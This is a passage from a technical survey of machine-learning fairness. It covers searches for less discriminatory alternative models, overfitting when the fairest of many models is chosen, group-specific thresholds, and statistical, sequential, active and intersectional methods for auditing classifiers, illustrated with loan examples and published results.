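Gillis, Meursault and Ustun proposed a systematic search in 2024. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the search uses a mixed-integer program to find linear classifiers on a fixed dataset, with limits on both the false positive and false negative rates. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers, so each applicant's decision can be exactly 0 or 1. The solver can therefore count approvals directly instead of using a surrogate. With enough time, this kind of solver can also prove that no linear rule does better on the dataset than the one it found, which retraining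 can't do. But the time can grow very quickly with the number of records, and the proof doesn't cover new applicants.

Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example of the risk when a court looks only at existing data. Suppose a plaintiff proposes a rule that approves only the people in the lender's old data who repaid, plus everyone who applied after the model was launched. If no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for future lending. A flexible neural network can do something similar less obviously. Developers normally detect this with held-out data, but the plaintiff may have used all the available records to find the alternative.

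They conclude that a court has to judge whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to perform well on new people, partly by considering whether it is much more complex than the original. A plaintiff could also use data collected after launch to choose between two models that the lender could not tell apart beforehand. Using these data may be unfair to the lender, but ignoring them could leave future applicants with the more discriminatory model.

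A lender might also object that any fairer model would be less useful. Laufer and colleagues measure usefulness as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ is the weight on false positives. They prove that an equally useful rule with no gap in approval rates is possible if the original model's usefulness is at most

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and b₁ and b₂ are the base rates, with group 1 having the higher one. In the loan example with λ = 1, the limit is 0.80, while the bank's classifier has a usefulness of 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. Arithmetic therefore doesn't force the bank to accept a gap. But this calculation uses the true outcomes, so, like Bell and colleagues' search, it doesn't show that a real model could do this.

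Finding the alternative can also be hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, even if the lender knows everything about the population. However, with that knowledge the lender could efficiently find a rule that is nearly the least discriminatory, so computational difficulty would be a weak defence if the law required an alternative to reduce the disparity by some minimum amount. A lender with only a sample of records isn't guaranteed to find such a rule efficiently.

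### Why the fairest of 100 models looks fairer than it is

Laufer and colleagues tested the simple method on Adult and German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. They varied the model by resampling the training data or, for some random forests, by changing the seed. From each set of 100 models, they chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on evaluation data, then measured its gap on separate test data. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the test data.

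| Dataset and model | Change in gap | Change in usefulness | Also fairest on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree, resampled | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Adult, random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| German Credit, all four versions | −1.4 to +0.2 | −0.6 to +0.3 | 0.4% to 1.8% |

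Selection helped on Adult, but not detectably on German Credit. On German Credit, using the evaluation data to find the fairest of 100 models worked little better than picking one at random, which would succeed about 1% of the time. The reductions on Adult were statistically significant over 2,000 repetitions, but each repetition drew new models and used the same test set, so the significance test does not account for chance in the choice of test applicants.

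Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap favours models that are fairer, but also models whose gaps are small by chance in the evaluation data. Suppose a bank trains 100 equally accurate models that each approve about half the applicants. Their population gaps in approval rates average 8 points, with a standard deviation of 2. The sampling error in each measured gap has a standard deviation of about 4 points with 300 validation applicants per group, and about 1 point with 5,000.

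| Validation applicants per group | Gap of the chosen model on validation data | Its expected population gap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 0 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

With the smaller validation set, the chosen model appears to have no gap, but it is only slightly fairer than a model picked at random. With 300 applicants per group, 2²/(2² + 4²) = 20% of the measured variation between models is real, so only a fifth of the apparent 8-point improvement is likely to remain on new applicants. With 5,000 per group, the share is 80%. These figures assume that the errors in the measured gaps are independent and follow a bell curve. In practice, all the models would be tested on the same people and share some of the error, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller.

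The bank should therefore report the gap on a third set of data that it used neither for training nor for selection, even if it only selected the fairest point at which to stop training. Ganesh and colleagues found that checking a single network after each of 50 training passes produced about as small a minimum gap as training 50 networks, with a fiftieth of the computation. But they measured that minimum on the same test data they used to find it, so the reported gap is probably too small.

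A good-faith search will often reject models that later turn out to be fairer. This happened about 70% of the time for random forests trained on the Adult dataset with new random seeds. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms for rejecting such models, because punishment could discourage them from searching at all.

### Setting a separate threshold for each group

Post-processing adjusts one model directly, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a training run happening to meet the criterion. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. For equal opportunity, the bank picks a point on each group's curve with the same true positive rate. Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates must match too, so the groups need to be at the same point.

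In the loan example, suppose the bank keeps group A's threshold unchanged, which gives a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 22.5%. The table shows three options for group B, with mistakes counted over both groups.

| Rule for group B | True positive rate | False positive rate | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as group A | 75% | 10% | 40 |
| Slightly lower threshold | 80% | 13.3% | 40 |
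| Lottery for 19% of applicants | 75% | 22.5% | 47.5 on average |

The second option approves four more people, two of whom would repay. It brings both gaps within ten points without increasing the total number of mistakes. The third option meets equalized odds exactly, but the bank ignores its model for a random 19% of group B and approves each of them with a probability of 75%. This raises group B's false positive rate to match group A's and helps nobody who would repay.

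Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, show how to find the best combination of group thresholds for any tolerance. Choosing at random between two thresholds can produce any point on the straight line between their points on the ROC curve, so each group can reach every point in the convex hull of its curve. A linear program chooses a point for each group that minimises the total loss from mistakes while keeping the differences between groups within the tolerance. In one of their examples, exact equality required randomising between thresholds, but a tolerance of five percentage points did not.

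Cruz and Hardt used this method to test the common belief that more sophisticated fairness methods do better than post-processing. Earlier comparisons often held post-processing to exact equality while allowing other methods a gap, and they often compared methods built on models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt corrected the first fault by giving every method the same tolerance.

They corrected the second with a step called unprocessing, which takes a model trained to be fair and resets its group thresholds to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. Post-processing can then start from the best scores, whichever method produced them.

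"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" reports experiments with 11,000 models trained on six datasets of between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. For each of five US census tasks, it compares 20 combinations of model and fairness method, including the reductions approach, with 50 random hyperparameter settings each. It selects the one model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing on validation data, then sets that model's group thresholds for every tolerance in one-percentage-point steps. On test data, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

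In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with one of the other fairness methods. Unprocessing removes the effect of the fairness thresholds, so the advantage must come from better scores, perhaps because some of these methods use much more computing time. One version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary boosted model.

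Woodworth and colleagues proved that post-processing can fail, but the failure didn't appear in these data. Cruz and Hardt suggest that boosted trees produce scores close to the true probabilities on tabular data of this kind, as Hardt and colleagues' theorem requires. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they studied equalized odds, not every fairness criterion.

Post-processing also requires the decision maker to know each person's group when making a decision. A bank that doesn't collect this information would have to guess it, and would apply the wrong threshold to some people. The reductions approach and the search over retrained models can avoid this problem because they need group membership only during development.

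Even if the bank has the information, using it may be illegal. Laufer and colleagues explain that US law treats explicit use of a protected characteristic as a separate form of discrimination, called disparate treatment. A lender that sets a different credit threshold for women to avoid one discrimination claim could therefore face another. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act expressly bans different cutoff scores based on race or sex.

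Finally, the developer needs enough data to set the thresholds. The census tasks had at least 120,000 validation records each, far more than most lenders or employers could collect for a small group. If group B has only 40 repaying applicants in the validation data, the standard error of its true positive rate is about seven points. A threshold that gives a true positive rate of 75% on those applicants could easily give 68% or 82% on new ones.

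## Testing a classifier on held-out data

An auditor who only compares the gap in held-out data with the tolerance will pass some unfair classifiers and fail some fair ones by chance. A useful audit also shows how far the measured gap could be from the population gap.

### Decisions to make before seeing the results

The auditor should write down the fairness criterion, the tolerance, the groups and the decision threshold before seeing the test results. In the loan example, the same classifier passed equal opportunity and failed demographic parity, so someone who has already seen the results can choose the criterion that gives the answer they want. Merging two groups or moving the threshold slightly can also change whether the classifier passes.

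In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) followed this rule when they audited models on four public datasets. They fixed each threshold before scoring any test records. For example, their hospital models flagged anyone whose predicted risk would have been in the top 10% of the training data. They also labelled every analysis as planned before the first run, planned later, or exploratory. Because some patients had several hospital stays, Zhang and Chu put all of a patient's records in either the training data or the test data.

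Next, the auditor calculates how many people the audit needs, based on the widest interval they can accept. The data must come from people whose records were not used to train the classifier, set thresholds or select the fairest of several models.

### How wide the interval is

For equal opportunity, let n_A and n_B be the numbers of qualified people (such as applicants who would repay) in the two groups, and r_A and r_B their true positive rates. The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap is

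(r_A − r_B) ± 1.96 × √[ r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B ]

If the auditor repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population gap.

Suppose there are 1,000 qualified people in group A and 100 in group B, and both true positive rates are near 80%. The interval then extends about 8 points on each side of the observed gap. If the observed gap is 5 points in group A's favour, the population gap could plausibly be anything from 3 points in group B's favour to 13 points in group A's. With a tolerance of 5 points, this result doesn't show whether the classifier meets the criterion.

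Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With a million qualified people in group A instead of 1,000, the margin would still be 7.8 points, but with 1,000 in each group it would fall to 3.5. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore measures the size of an audit by the minimum number of people required from each group.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that this kind of interval is accurate for demographic parity in large samples. In small samples it can be badly wrong. If the classifier approves all ten people in a group, the formula assigns no uncertainty to that group's approval rate. When any combination of group and decision contains fewer than 30 people, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method that starts by treating every approval rate as equally plausible. After ten approvals out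 of ten, this method gives a 95% interval for the approval rate from 72% to almost 100%.

Some groups are too small for a test to show that a classifier disadvantages them. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier refuses 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before a test at the 5% level can show a disadvantage.

The interval also shows which verdicts are fragile. Zhang and Chu kept the records and thresholds fixed but changed how computers ran the models. In one case, a language model with 24 billion parameters predicted whether people were employed. Its demographic parity gap between men and women was 5.7 points at standard numerical precision and 4.2 points in an 8-bit version, so only the 8-bit version met a 5-point tolerance. In their other tests, lower precision changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark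 and none of the other 43.

### Who has to prove what

A statistical test rejects a hypothesis only if the data would be surprising if the hypothesis were true. Ferrara and colleagues test the hypothesis that there is no gap and report a violation if they can reject it. If they can't, the classifier may be fair, or the sample may be too small to tell.

An auditor who wants evidence of fairness has to start from the opposite hypothesis, that the gap exceeds the tolerance, and try to reject it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. A simple, slightly strict version checks whether the whole 95% interval lies within the tolerance. The table applies both approaches to invented audits with a tolerance of 5 points and true positive rates near 80%.

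| Qualified people (A / B) | Observed gap | 95% interval | Shows some gap? | Shows gap above 5? | Shows gap within 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 100 | 5 | −3.2 to 13.2 | no | no | no |
| 1,000 / 100 | 0 | −8.2 to 8.2 | no | no | no |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | yes | no | yes |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 8 | 6.4 to 9.6 | yes | yes | no |

The first three classifiers pass if a critic has to prove a violation, but only the third passes if the developer has to prove compliance. The observed rates in the second row are identical, but group B has only 100 qualified people, which is too few to show compliance.

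The third row shows why the tolerance should be part of the hypothesis. A test for any gap would fail this classifier, although its gap is clearly within 5 points. With enough data, such a test will fail almost every real classifier, because two groups' rates are rarely exactly equal.

The burden of proof also affects how much data companies collect. If the critic has to prove a violation, a company can improve its chances of passing by auditing as few people as possible. If the company has to prove compliance, it has a reason to collect more data, but a fair lender with few customers from one group may never be able to pass. For a decision such as detention, where an undetected violation is very harmful, putting the burden on the developer seems reasonable.

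Equalized odds involves two gaps, and an auditor can show compliance only if the confidence intervals for both lie within the tolerance. One interval entirely outside the tolerance is enough to show a violation. Since either interval could produce a false alarm, the auditor should use somewhat wider intervals when testing for a violation.

Showing compliance takes far more data when the population gap is close to the tolerance. The next table gives the number of qualified people needed in each group for an 80% chance that the whole interval lies within 5 points.

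| Population gap | Qualified people per group |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,350 |
| 2 points | 2,800 |
| 3 points | 6,300 |
| 4 points | 25,000 |

If qualified members of group B make up 5% of all applicants, a random sample needs about 56,000 applicants to include 2,800 of them. Sampling each group separately would require fewer applicants. Training to a stricter tolerance, the precaution suggested earlier against fairness overfitting, can also reduce the number of people the audit needs.

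### A guaranteed test and its price

Woodworth and colleagues give a test of equalized odds with a guarantee that holds for any population. The auditor measures the gaps in true and false positive rates and flags the classifier if the larger one exceeds α/2, where α is the tolerance. The guarantee requires more than

16 × log(32/δ) / (α² × P)

people, where δ is the permitted probability of error and P is the share of the population in the smallest combination of group and outcome. With at least that many people, the test will clear a classifier with no population gap, and flag one with a gap of α or more, with probability above 1 − δ.

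If the tolerance is 5 points, the error probability is 5% and the smallest combination contains 5% of the population, the formula gives a required sample size of about 827,000 people. About 41,000 of them would belong to the smallest combination.

The normal approximation behind the earlier interval gives a much smaller sample size. Suppose qualified people from each group make up 5% of the population, and the classifier approves about 80% of them. To keep the margin for the gap in true positive rates to 2.5 percentage points, the auditor needs about 1,970 qualified people per group, or 39,000 people in total. The guaranteed bound is 21 times as large, for four reasons.

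| What the guaranteed bound does | Effect on sample size |
|---|---|
| Allows the errors in two groups' rates to add up fully, though independent errors often partly cancel | × 2 |
| Allows for only half the expected number of people in the smallest combination | × 2 |
| Assumes the rate that is hardest to estimate, 50%, instead of 80% | × 1.6 |
| Covers all four rates at once, with a formula that is safe for any population | × 3.4 |

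The normal approximation is better for planning an ordinary audit, as long as no group is tiny. The bound is more useful in proofs, where nobody knows the rates in advance.

Neither number is enough to certify every classifier within the tolerance. The guarantee covers only gaps of exactly zero and gaps of at least 5 points. A classifier with a population gap of 2.5 points, right at the cutoff, would fail about half the time no matter how much data the auditor collected.

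### Comparing real groups with invented ones

Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, test equalized odds by giving people random group labels. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants who would repay belong to group A. The auditor gives each of the 100 a new label at random, with a 60% chance of A, and does the same for the applicants who would default, using the group proportions among them. Among people with the same outcome, the new labels are unrelated to the classifier's decisions, so equalized odds holds for the new labels apart from chance differences.

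The auditor then measures the gap with the invented labels and repeats the process, say, 999 times. If nine of these gaps are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1%. A gap this large would be unusual if equalized odds held.

The main advantage of the method is that it also works when a model predicts a number or chooses among several classes. For a predicted number, Romano and colleagues train a small neural network to guess the model's prediction from a person's true outcome and group. If the guesses are more accurate with the real groups than with the invented ones, the prediction depends on the group in a way that equalized odds forbids. (The algorithm in the paper counts the comparisons in the wrong direction for this statistic, so it would give violations large p-values.)

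In a simulation where one group made up 90% of the population, an ordinary linear model had a typical error of 1.79 for the majority and 4.96 for the minority, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. After training with a penalty based on the same invented labels, the errors were 3.35 for the majority and 3.07 for the minority, and the p-value was 0.452. The second test found no sign of a violation, but this doesn't show that the model satisfies equalized odds.

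Romano and colleagues also tested models that predict use of medical services, crime rates and the ranking of nursery school applications, with 20 random splits of each dataset. Ordinary models had small p-values. The p-values of models trained for equalized odds were mostly spread between 0 and 1, as they would be if the criterion held. Each test on the crime data used only about 400 communities, so it could easily have missed a moderate violation. The researchers had also tuned the models on the full datasets, partly to pass this test, and they acknowledge that the results are still somewhat optimistic.

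A p-value also doesn't measure how large a gap is. Romano and colleagues write that there is no known way to certify equalized odds, or put a precise limit on the violation, when a model predicts numbers or multiple classes. For yes-or-no decisions, the interval already gives such a limit, so it is usually more informative than the resampling test. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (2020) offers another test of exact fairness, which uses predicted probabilities instead of final decisions.

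### Audits that can stop at any time

The tests so far assume that the auditor chooses the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. Testing every week as new decisions arrive, and stopping at the first significant result, makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor checks a fair classifier ten times at evenly spaced points, using a test with a nominal error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

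Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the classifier is unfair. The gambler starts with $1. In each round, the auditor looks at one new person from each group, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)

where a decision is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the decisions, using the results of earlier rounds. If λ is 0.35, the wealth rises by 35% when the bank approves only the person from group A, falls by 35% when it approves only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

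If both groups have the same approval rate, the gambler can't expect to gain from any bet. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, no matter how long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore check the gambler's total after every round and report a violation as soon as it reaches $20.

In the loan example, the approval rates are 54% and 36%. A gambler who knew the best stake would need about 90 pairs of applicants to reach $20. To detect a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 75%, the same gambler would need about 840 pairs of qualified people. A real auditor has to learn the stake along the way, which takes longer. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds is at most proportional to

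(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

where Δ is the population gap and α is the permitted false alarm rate. Halving the gap therefore makes this bound a little more than four times as large.

Experiments on credit, census and health insurance data compared betting with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle group labels. The permutation tests raised far too many false alarms when they weren't corrected for repeated testing, and the corrected versions usually took longer than betting to find a real violation. Betting was almost always the fastest method at a given false alarm rate.

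The auditor can add a tolerance by subtracting it from the difference in each bet. Two gamblers then play, one betting on each direction of the gap, and each must reach $40 to keep the total false alarm rate at 5%. Detection slows sharply as the gap approaches the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 6 takes at least 25 times as long to detect as a gap of 10, according to the formula.

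However, Chugg and colleagues allow negative stakes in the version with a tolerance, so a gambler can also win by betting that the gap is smaller than the tolerance. With a perfectly fair classifier, that gambler would eventually get rich and the auditor would wrongly report a violation. Allowing only stakes that pay off when the gap is larger than the tolerance fixes this.

An auditor can use the opposite bets to prove compliance. One gambler bets that the gap is less than 5 points in group A's favour, and another bets the same for group B. If both have reached $20, the auditor can conclude that the gap is within the tolerance, with at most a 5% chance of error. Without these bets, a gambler's failure to get rich is only weak evidence of fairness.

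If the audit ends early, Chugg and colleagues allow the auditor one final random draw. An auditor who ends with $8 would report a violation with probability 8/20, or 40%. This makes the test more sensitive and keeps the false alarm rate within its limit, but a company could reasonably object to failing an audit because of a random draw.

The method also works with more than two groups, and *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends betting tests to many streams of data at once.

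### Choosing whom to ask about

An outside auditor may be able to submit any real or invented applicant to a classifier and see the decision. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask whether choosing these applicants carefully can reduce the number needed to estimate the demographic parity gap. They assume the auditor knows the classifier's hypothesis class and how people's features are distributed in each group.

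The auditor starts with a list of every model in the class, queries the classifier, and removes the models that disagree with its answers. The auditor chooses each query to minimize the number of queries still needed in the worst case. The audit ends when all the models still on the list have nearly the same fairness gap.

Yan and Zhang's method guarantees that any model in the company's hypothesis class that agrees with the recorded answers has a gap close to the estimate. Random sampling doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the class is so flexible that the auditor can't infer anything about the model's answers for some people from its answers for others. If the auditor checks half of one group, the company could later switch to a model that gives the same answers for those people but different ones for the rest, changing the gap by up to 50 points.

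No deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case than Yan and Zhang's, but choosing the best queries is computationally intractable. They also give a more practical version that needs somewhat more queries and relies on a subroutine that always finds the best-fitting model in the class, much as the reductions approach does.

The reduction in queries is clearest for linear classifiers when each group's features follow a bell curve. The auditor changes one feature at a time and repeatedly halves an interval to find where the decision flips. With 20 features and a permitted error of one percentage point, estimating one group's approval rate this way takes about 550 queries, compared with about 9,600 for a random sample. But some of the 550 queries could describe applicants more than 100,000 standard deviations from the average, and a real lending system would probably reject these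 as invalid.

Yan and Zhang prove that for very flexible model classes, on some populations, no method can do much better than random sampling. Choosing queries also doesn't help much with equal opportunity or equalized odds, because nobody knows whether an invented applicant would repay.

In its main setup, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) instead trains a predictor on 1,155 models with known gaps. The predictor then estimates a new model's gap from that model's answers to a set of queries. This method needs fewer queries but more computing time, because the auditor first has to train models that resemble the one under audit.

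In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) aim to estimate the gap without revealing the whole model to the auditor. Each query contains one person from every group, and the company reports only the differences between the model's decisions about them. The auditor keeps a list of possible patterns of differences and asks only about combinations of people for which those patterns predict different answers. Ajarra and Basu prove that in some cases learning the differences is strictly easier than reconstructing the model.

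The method only partly protects the company's model. If the bank reports a difference of +1 between two applicants, the auditor knows the bank approved the first and refused the second. Only a difference of zero leaves the auditor unsure whether the bank approved both or refused both.

Ajarra and Basu tested the new method on COMPAS, German Credit and a student dataset. After 1,000 queries, the new method generally had a much smaller error than random sampling. Reconstruction sometimes had almost no error, because the true model was on the auditor's list of candidates. On COMPAS, the new method's error was 0.002 percentage points and Yan and Zhang's was 0.005, but both errors are far too small to matter in practice.

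A company might also lie, so Ajarra and Basu developed a version that asks several similar questions and takes the most common answer. In a test on COMPAS in which the company could falsify up to 40% of its answers, the error rose from 1.9 to 2.1 points, while the error of reconstruction rose from 0 to 7.4. These figures come from only five runs. The guarantee also assumes that the company falsifies any given answer less than half the time, so it doesn't cover a company that shows auditors one model and uses another for its customers.

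## Auditing many small and overlapping groups

A classifier can have equal approval rates by sex and by race and still treat combinations of the two very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example. Restated in terms of loans, a bank approves every Black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the approval rates are:

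| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks only the totals will find no gap. If people who would repay are equally common in all four combinations, the classifier also satisfies equal opportunity for sex and for race.

*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes the US case *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which a similar problem came up. Five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. The court found no sex discrimination and did not let them sue specifically as Black women. The judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

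### How fast the groups multiply

With n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ⁿ full combinations. Including broader groups, such as all women under 40, brings the total to 3ⁿ − 1. Ten attributes give 1,024 full combinations and 59,048 groups in all. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 combinations for a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, without including age.

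Each group's sample shrinks as the number of groups grows. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) divides 4,522 training records from Adult into 228 groups, with an average of about 20 people each. About five of the 20 people in a typical group have high incomes, so changing the decision for one of those five changes the group's true positive rate by 20 percentage points.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a classifier is fair to all 228 groups and the auditor tests each one at the 5% level, about 11 will fail by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the tests. Each confidence interval then extends 3.7 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, and the auditor needs about 3.6 times as many people to keep it as narrow as before. With 2,592 groups, the interval extends only to 4.3 standard errors.

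Small samples are the bigger problem. For a group of 20 with an approval rate near 50%, the margin of error is 22 percentage points without any correction and 41 with the correction for 228 groups.

### Choosing which groups to protect

Kearns and colleagues point out that an auditor can't require fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. They therefore consider only groups with a simple description. One family of such groups is conjunctions, such as people who are Black, female and over 50. Another is halfspaces, where a person belongs to the group if a weighted sum of their attributes exceeds a threshold.

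They also weight each gap by the size of the group. For demographic parity, the criterion is

group's share of the population × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. In the opening example, each combination has a weighted gap of 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5 points. The weighting makes the amount of data manageable, because the auditor doesn't need a precise rate for a tiny group. For a fixed classifier, the number of records needed to check all the combinations grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

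But the weighting also removes protection from small groups. If γ is one percentage point, a bank can refuse every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still meet the criterion. Himmelreich and colleagues object that the smallest groups may include the people most in need of protection.

They also argue that the weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a classifier is correct for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 points. If the auditor collects more records from the group and its share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 14 points, although the classifier treats the group no worse. The auditor can avoid this by using the group's share of the population instead of its share of the data, but small groups would still have little protection.

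### Why finding the worst group is hard

A computer can easily check 59,048 groups one by one. With 50 attributes, or with continuous attributes such as income, there are too many, so the auditor needs a way to search for the worst group without checking every one. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning.

Agnostic learning means finding a rule in a given class to predict yes-or-no labels, without assuming that any rule in the class is perfect. Weak learning requires only a rule somewhat better than guessing, and only when the class contains a rule clearly better than guessing.

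The proof treats the classifier's decisions as the labels. Suppose the bank approves half of all applicants, and a group with share α of the population has an approval rate β above the average. If you predict approval for everyone in the group and refusal for everyone else, you will be right with probability

1/2 + 2αβ

In the opening example, α is 0.25 and β is 0.50 for Black men, so the prediction is right 75% of the time and wrong only about white women. Any group with a gap therefore gives a rule that beats guessing, and any such rule gives a group with a gap.

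Suppose someone has a hard learning problem and an auditing program that always finds an unfair group if there is one. They can give the program the labels from their problem as if these were a bank's decisions. The description of the group it finds is then a rule that predicts the labels better than guessing. A fast auditor that always worked would therefore also be a fast weak learner.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no such learner exists for conjunctions or halfspaces. Even when some conjunction matches 99% of the labels, finding a halfspace that matches 51% is NP-hard. By the formula above, the worst group could have a weighted gap of 24.5 points, out of a maximum of 25, and a fast auditor could still miss it. Woodworth and colleagues' hardness theorem was about training a fair classifier, but this result shows that checking a finished one can also be intractable.

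Real data may be easier to audit than the worst case. Hsu and colleagues study attributes that follow bell curves. When the auditor checks only halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, their algorithm finds a group close to the worst one in polynomial time for any fixed margin of error. For halfspaces in general, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful audit even with such data, assuming that a problem used in cryptography is hard.

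*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to halfspaces through the centre. The two findings are compatible because the new one applies when the permitted error shrinks as the number of attributes grows. For these halfspaces, an auditor can find large gaps efficiently but may miss small ones.

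### Searching with linear regression

In practice, Kearns and colleagues use linear regression to search for groups that the classifier treats unfairly. They tested this on the Communities and Crime dataset, which covers 1,994 US communities and has 18 protected attributes, most of them about race. To audit false positive rates, they take the low-crime communities and measure how much more often than average the classifier wrongly labels each one as high-crime. They then fit a regression that predicts this difference from the 18 attributes. The communities with positive predictions form one candidate group. They use a similar regression to look for communities with unusually few false positives.

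They first used the reductions approach to train a classifier that was fair to 36 groups, each consisting of the communities above or below the mean on one attribute. After 13 rounds, the gaps in false positive rates were below 3 points. The regression then found an unfair group containing 67% of the communities. These were roughly the places whose police forces had relatively many Black or Hispanic officers or relatively few Asian officers.

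Kearns and colleagues report that this group's false positive rate was 26 points above the average, an increase of 61%. That implies an average of about 43%, so false positives alone would give the classifier an error of about 30%, no better than predicting low crime everywhere. Yet they describe the classifier as reasonably accurate. The figures make more sense if 26% was the group's own rate and the average was 16%, a gap of about 10 points. The researchers trained and audited on the same records, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 3 points in a search like this, so the unfairness was probably real.

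They then used the regression during training, adding a penalty in each round for the worst group it found. The resulting classifiers ranged from one with 12% error and a weighted gap of 2.5 points to one with 21% error and almost no detectable gap. These results also come from the training data.

If the regression finds an unfair group, the auditor can confirm the gap on new records. But the regression can also miss an unfair group, as it would in the opening example. Neither sex nor race on its own affects the average approval rate there, so a linear regression on the two attributes predicts 50% for all four combinations. Adding a term for the combination of sex and race would fix this, but the auditor may not know which of many combinations to add. With only a few categorical attributes, checking every group is safer.

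Hsu and colleagues note that regression offers no guarantee, even in principle. They also warn that a mixed-integer solver's failure to find an unfair group doesn't prove fairness, because numerical errors and shortcuts in commercial solvers can make the result unreliable. An auditor who finds no violation should therefore report which groups they searched and how.

### Certifying and flagging

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certification, which identifies groups for which the gap is acceptably small, from flagging, which identifies groups for which it is too large. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they apply a stricter standard to certification.

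For certification, they limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of issuing even one false certificate. They use the bootstrap, in which the auditor repeatedly samples the held-out records with replacement. For each sample, the auditor calculates how far each group's gap moves, relative to what is normal for a group of that size, and keeps only the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements determines the margins for all the groups.

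This method accounts for overlap between groups. For example, the group of all women includes Black women, so the errors in the two groups' measured gaps tend to be positively correlated. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this correlation and can be stricter than necessary.

An auditor who only wants to state that every group passes doesn't need a correction for multiple testing. The statement is false only if at least one group has too large a gap, and an ordinary 5% test limits the chance of passing that group to 5%. However, every group must then pass its own test, which is difficult for the smallest groups.

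When flagging groups, Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the groups' p-values from smallest to largest. With 48 groups and a limit of 10%, the auditor compares the first p-value with 10% × 1/48, the second with 10% × 2/48, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that group and all the groups before it. If the procedure flags ten groups, you would expect at most about one false flag.

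They applied both methods to COMPAS records on 6,781 defendants, with groups based on race, sex and age. When they looked for groups with false positive rates more than 5 points above average, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the high rates were concentrated in the younger groups. When they looked for groups with positive predictive values more than 5 points below average, they flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

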